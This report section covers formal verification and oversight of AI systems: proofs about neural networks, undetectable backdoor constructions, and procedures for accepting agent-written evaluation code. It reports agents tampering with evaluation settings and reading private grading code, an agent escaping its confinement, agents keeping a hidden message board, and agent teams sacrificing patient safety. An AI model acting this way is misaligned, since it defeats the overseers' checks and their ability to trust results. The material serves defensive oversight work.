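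Katz and colleagues studied neural networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five numerical inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved for many of the networks that, within set ranges of these inputs, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

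Proofs about image classifiers usually show that no small change to the pixels of a given picture changes its label. The annual competition for neural network verifiers has included VGG-16, a classifier with about 138 million weights. Some language models have around a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many.

Besides the obstacle of size, this specification doesn't require correct labels. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" meets it, just as the program that always returns 0 meets the requirement never to read outside the list. Each theorem also covers only one picture and small variations of it. For text, it is unclear what would count as a small change, since adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning.

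### Compact proofs from interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network has learned, and that explanation can shorten a proof. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used this report's example, training 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest number in a short list.

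There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64, so this soon becomes impossible for longer lists. The network mostly attends to the largest number in a list and copies it to the output, so a shorter proof can bound how far the weights depart from this pattern without running every list.

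Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of such proofs. The shorter ones relied on more understanding of the network and tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. The guarantees were better when the explanation matched the network more closely. The main difficulty was the many small deviations in the weights that have no apparent pattern. Unless these can be explained, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer, and these worst cases add up.

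The method works, but only for single-layer networks, and it guarantees only that at least a certain share of answers is right for lists of a fixed length. Dafny's proof of the ordinary program covers all lists of any length. Nobody has come close to a compact proof about a large language model, and researchers lack both the explanation and the specification that such a proof would need.

Another approach is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and discard the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method turned a network's learned way of adding numbers into Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof covers only the extracted algorithm, so it gives no guarantee for the network on inputs where the two differ.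 A natural solution is to run the extracted program instead of the network, as Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest.

### Undetectable backdoors

A hostile producer can make a network even harder to check. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their two main constructions rely on different assumptions.

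The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case it gives whatever answer the attacker chose. The sabotaged largest-number program had a single trigger number, but here the key holder can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. As long as the signatures are secure, someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

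The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read all the weights and the training data. The producer follows a standard training procedure but tampers with the random numbers used at the start. The proof applies to certain simple networks with one layer of random features and assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern cryptography is hard to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve it, the backdoors might become detectable.

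The result also implies that, for nearly all honestly trained networks of this kind, a sound, efficient verifier can't prove that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the verifier could distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, for which the claim is false and so can't be proved, and the theorem rules this out. With ordinary programs, a supervisor can reject whatever lacks a proof and expect an honest producer to supply one, but an honest producer of these networks would usually have no proof to give.

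The theorem does not show that every model can hide a backdoor this well. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built transformers with cryptographic backdoors that testers cannot feasibly trigger, even with the weights, but this is a weaker property than being undetectable.

A supervisor can also defend against a backdoor without finding it. One way is to choose the random numbers for training and check that the producer followed the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that a supervisor can sometimes remove a backdoor from a finished model. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and a model gives it except on the trigger 10, where it returns 0. To get the right answer for 10, the supervisor picks a random number, say 4, runs the model on 14 and 4, and subtracts the results to get 42 − 12 = 30. The model never receives 10 as an input. This method requires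 the right answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, which advice from a chatbot does not.

### Dickson's objections and the world model

The other great difficulty is the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

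*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the first objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof could become irrelevant the next time physics is revised. Omohundro answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. Another commenter replied that nobody could predict how water freezes under high pressure from the basic laws of physics without looking at experiments.

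Omohundro is probably right about the laws of physics, but Dickson's objection doesn't depend on whether he is. Proving an action safe requires connecting those laws to hospitals, people and cells, and we learn those connections mostly from observation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't provide.

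The difficulty of a proof depends greatly on the theorem, as DNA synthesisers show. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, this takes an ordinary software proof and assurance that the hardware can't be bypassed. Proving that no permitted sequence could harm anyone is much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology well enough to do this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

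A commenter on Dickson's post gave an example of the same difficulty that doesn't involve biology. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet, they would have to describe every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found.

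Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general answers. First, every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps people look for mistakes, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Second, an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only how one chosen plan will turn out, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome that the specification covers.

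### Probabilistic bounds and narrow systems

A weaker guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This limit falls quickly as a system keeps running. With an error rate of one in a million and one step per second, the guarantee drops to about 37% after a million steps, or less than 12 days. Keeping it at 99% for that time requires an error rate of about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, establishing that rate from observation alone would take about 300 million independent steps without an error, or nine and a half years at one per second. People would also have to assume that conditions don't change, but Dalrymple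 and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

The numbers are better for narrow systems in surroundings that engineers understand. For neural networks that control equipment such as a power grid, Ammann proposes in *Safeguarded AI* using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the equipment settles into a stable state. Similarly, the proof of the largest-number program used |L| − k, which fell in every round, to show that the loop would end. AI can search for a suitable function, and a small, trusted checker can confirm that it works. The result still depends on the description of the grid.

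Engineers can sometimes prove something about a whole system even when they cannot specify one of its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but the rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian is much easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding a monitor that checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when they don't.

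### Verifying the software around the model

The most practical reply to Dickson is to prove theorems about ordinary software that limits what a model can do, such as its sandbox or the program that grants permissions. In the comments, Omohundro described this as the main aim and gave the example of infrastructure whose cryptographic keys AI attackers provably cannot extract. Omohundro also argued that engineers can design these systems to be easy to verify.

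One commenter called this useful only as a supplement, because a misaligned system could act outside the protected infrastructure or build its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said the designs that would guarantee safety require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified tools, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

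Security experts rate formal verification of security properties, such as preventing a model from sending out data without permission, fairly highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible areas of work, and they placed it ninth in importance. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, though the ranking came from the people consulted.

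A program that contains an AI can be sound and still block the wrong actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents while they run is the only formal approach with demonstrated use in production. Such monitoring usually provides guarantees about only the agent's next step or next few steps. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in tasks being completed safely.

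Britain's main programme on Guaranteed Safe AI has also moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

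In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on a specialist machine-learning team because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical-world applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

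The first applications are in cybersecurity, where proof has a good record. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA will have a separate team attack each verified system. This is a sensible addition because attackers can look for the assumptions a proof depends on.

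ARIA has kept some of the more ambitious research. Its *Funded projects* still lists active work on certifying AI agents in the world and on a logic for verified machine learning. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

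## Combining the checks and deciding whether to accept

A laboratory uses safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model, so a fault in the software that runs them could lead it to release a dangerous one. Suppose an AI agent submits a 10,000-line change to that software. The change passes the agent's own tests, but nobody has time to read all of it carefully. The laboratory can still make a good decision about whether to accept the change if it puts most of its effort into checking the lines where a fault would do the most harm.

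### An acceptance procedure

The engineers first divide the change according to the worst thing a fault could do. With invented line counts, the result might look like this:

| Part of the change | Lines | Worst likely result of a fault | Checks before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 400 | A dangerous model passes | Full specification and proof, hidden tests, a person reads every line |
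| Sandbox and permissions | 600 | A model under test reaches the internet or its own grading code | Proof of safety properties, attacks by a separate team, a person reads every line |
| Running tasks and storing results | 3,000 | Results disappear or end up under the wrong model's name | Property-based tests, comparison with the old version, AI review, a person reads a random sample |
| The agent's own tests | 4,000 | Weak tests create false confidence | Mutation testing |
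| Charts and screens | 2,000 | A misleading display | Unit tests, AI review, a look at the output |

How strictly the engineers check each part of the program should depend more on what it can access than on its purpose. If the chart code can write to the results database, a fault in that code could change a score. The engineers should remove that permission or check the chart code as strictly as the scoring code. They should also run the agent's tests in a sandbox and keep them out of the finished program, to prevent an attack like the one on liblzma.

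Two people then read the specifications for the scoring and the sandbox. One uses the evaluation results to make release decisions, and the other knows the formal language. Neither should have written the agent's instructions, because whoever wrote them could repeat a misunderstanding. Before looking at the code, they write some cases with the answers they expect and check whether the specifications give those answers.

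Suppose the software gives each run a danger score from 0 to 100 and uses the largest-number program to report the highest. The agent has decided to record a crashed run as 0. The program is correct and has a valid proof, but if a model does something dangerous and the run then crashes, the report won't show it. The person who relies on the results is probably more likely than the language expert to ask about crashed runs.

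After the automatic checks, the engineers have the old and new versions score the same stored logs, and somebody has to explain every difference in the scores. The logs should include some from a model that ought to fail, because if the new version passes that model, something is wrong with the new version.

The engineers then choose between four outcomes:

- They reject the change if it edits the specification, the hidden tests or the list of permitted axioms, or if it contains something with no innocent purpose, such as a table of expected answers. They also re-examine the agent's earlier work.
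- They ask for a simpler version if a proof gets stuck without a counterexample, or if nobody can explain part of the scoring or sandbox code. Scoring a few thousand runs doesn't require clever code.
- They send the change back if they find an ordinary fault. They tell the agent which rule it broke, but keep the test that exposed the fault secret.
- They accept the change if it passes every check assigned to it and a named person signs a list of what nobody checked.

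Overseers should also limit resubmissions. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing the checks, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten different faulty versions will pass. An honest agent usually improves its work between attempts, but after two or three failures it is safer for a person to take over that part of the work.

### The arithmetic of layers

If three checks each miss 10% of faults, and they miss them independently, 0.1% of faults get past all three. Out of 1,000 faults, the first check misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1 of those 10.

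Now suppose half of each check's misses are the same 50 faults, which all three checks miss. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950 faults, and if those misses are independent, an average of only about 0.14 of these faults get past all three. In total, about 50 faults, or 5%, get through, 50 times as many as before. Each check still catches 90% of faults, so measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem. The engineers have to plant faults and see which ones every check misses.

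The shared misses also determine which improvements help:

| Improvement to the three checks | Faults that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Add a fourth check that misses 10%, including the same 50 faults | 50 |
| Halve each check's other misses | 50 |
| Add a check that misses 40% of all faults, independently of the others | 20 |

Adding a mediocre check with different weaknesses therefore helps far more than adding another good check with the same ones. The most valuable way to make the checks differ is probably to base one on a second, independent account of what the software should do. If the tests, the proof and the AI reviewer all rely on the agent's description, they can all miss the same mistake, such as a misreading of the rule about crashed runs. Combining different kinds of check, such as a proof and tests on the real machine, is also worth the extra work.

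Using a different company's model as a second reviewer is cheap and probably helps somewhat, though Song's two models missed many of the same errors. Asking the same model for a fifth review rarely adds much. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”*, by a specialist in checking computer chips and self-driving cars, recommends using another company's model because related models may fail in the same way without communicating. It also recommends paraphrasing material before the checking model sees it, which makes sense for the agent's description of its work, but a paraphrase of the code might remove or add a fault.

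These calculations apply to accidental faults. A hostile producer that knows the checks would choose one of the 50 faults they all miss, and its chance of success could be close to 100%. For the scoring and sandbox code, the laboratory therefore needs proofs and tests that the producer has not seen, as well as reviewers.

### Keeping the checker out of the producer's reach

Checks also fail together if the agent being checked can alter them. If the agent has a 1% chance of being able to change the file that records the verdicts, adding more checks that write to the same file cannot reduce the risk below 1%.

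According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Even reading the grading code undermines a check, because an agent that has seen it, like one that has seen hidden tests, can tailor its output to pass.

The checks should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account that the producer cannot use. The producer submits its files and receives only a verdict and a description of any fault. Before each run, the checking machine restores its tests and settings from a trusted copy. It stores its logs where the producer has no write access.

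When a change alters the evaluation software, the laboratory must not use the new version to help approve that change, so it uses the old version and separate tools until it has accepted the change. If the agent runs on a model that the software will later evaluate, the agent could also make that evaluation easier to pass, which is another reason for people to read every line of the scoring code.

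### Teams of agents

A 10,000-line change may come from a team of agents, each working on one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. Each team had a manager agent and eight coders. In one task, they built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

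The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half the sepsis cases, and the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

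Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

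The main reason for the gap in the sepsis task seems to be that no agent treated the whole program as its responsibility. An AI model that read the transcripts found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the models, differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not control how much each team tested. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

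Review within the team did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat didn't either. The most reliable remedy combined two changes:

1. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work.
2. The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file.

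The lead seems to have helped by making the team test and fix more. The document by itself barely changed how often teams tested and probably just made the coders more cautious.

The experiments used only Claude models and goals that conflicted by design, so they were a better measure of which goal a team favoured than of how well it found accidental faults. Still, a laboratory loses little by requiring a safety lead and a test of the assembled change. Because the lead is part of the team that produced the change, its approval cannot replace any of the outside checks.

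### Comprehension audits

An engineer may also approve the change because every check passed, without being able to explain how the new scoring works as a whole. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it.

An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment, a new training method or a major software change, and studies it. The auditor then calls the contributors to a meeting at short notice, so they have little time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

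Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it, but nobody has to understand everything. The standard is highest for the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind them. For results, the team has to show reasonable familiarity and care. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

The auditor grades the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in understanding is enough for a failure. Development of the contribution then stops, and no system that depends on it can be released, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The contributors can appeal,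 but the restrictions remain during the appeal. Individuals should face no penalty, because fear of one would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

A fairly small number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If the responsible teams don't understand 25% of contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Random audits could easily miss a single badly understood change, so auditors should deliberately include the scoring code because it is important.

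Bodkin and colleagues also found signs that human attention is declining. In the public AI projects they studied, the number of human review comments per line of code fell between early 2024 and mid-2026, to 36% of the earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and 46% for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure, since a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

No laboratory has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would grade consistently or whether the meetings would expose much. A team can also understand a program that is wrong. It could explain its scoring code perfectly and still see nothing wrong with recording a crashed run as 0, although a question about how the code fails might make the team reconsider.

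The audits would also require outsiders with deep access to a company. OpenAI has begun to provide such access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside assessors. Their job is to evaluate models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators includes testing what the staff understand.

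### Safety cases

To make the final decision, somebody has to put all these results together. In other dangerous industries, engineers do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts, which the laboratory could fill in like this:

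| Part | For the new evaluation software |
|---|---|
| Objective | The software reports a failure whenever a model's danger score exceeds the limit |
| Argument | The scoring is correct, no run disappears, and a model cannot alter its own results |
| Evidence | The proof, the test results, the reviewers' record on planted faults, and the attack team's report |
| Scope | This version, on these machines, for these kinds of evaluation |

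The safety case should state the limits of each result: the failure rate that the tests can rule out, the proof's trusted base and the AI reviewer's measured recall. If an engineer later changes the scoring code, the old proof no longer supports the argument. The software's results also serve as evidence in a separate safety case about the model being evaluated, so a scoring fault could undermine that case too.

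OpenAI does not claim to have full safety cases yet. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" but argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, explains how evidence affects the company's decisions. According to a summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

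OpenAI relies on four layers: the model's alignment, its confinement, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. An incident in September shows why a safety case needs details about each layer. An agent in training got through a gap in its confinement and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The statement "monitoring detects escapes" would have been true but would have omitted this delay. OpenAI afterwards added blocks in two independent layers. It also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's program has no way to stop.

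A safety case can still omit a situation that nobody tested. Chip designers use coverage-driven verification to find such gaps. They list the ways situations can differ, combine them into a map, and record which combinations they have tested. Foretellix proposes doing the same for the behaviour of AI models and treating every untested combination as a remaining risk. When a situation causes a failure, engineers fix the fault and add that kind of situation to the map.

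The method would also suit the evaluation software. Suppose a run can end in four ways (finishing, crashing, timing out or stopping early), there are five kinds of evaluation, and a run can use one agent, several agents or a human helper. There are then 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. If the tests cover only 51, they could all pass while nine combinations remain untested, perhaps including some in which the run crashes.

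The map shows only the differences that somebody thought to list. In Foretellix's own example, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board for months, and it went unnoticed because no check was designed to find one. The map would have exposed this gap only if it had already included communication between agents. The proposal is also based on experience with chips and cars rather than a trial at an AI laboratory. But it gives the engineers a clear rule. They can send the change back if an untested combination affects the scoring or the sandbox, and add any other untested combinations to the list of unchecked items that a named person has to sign.
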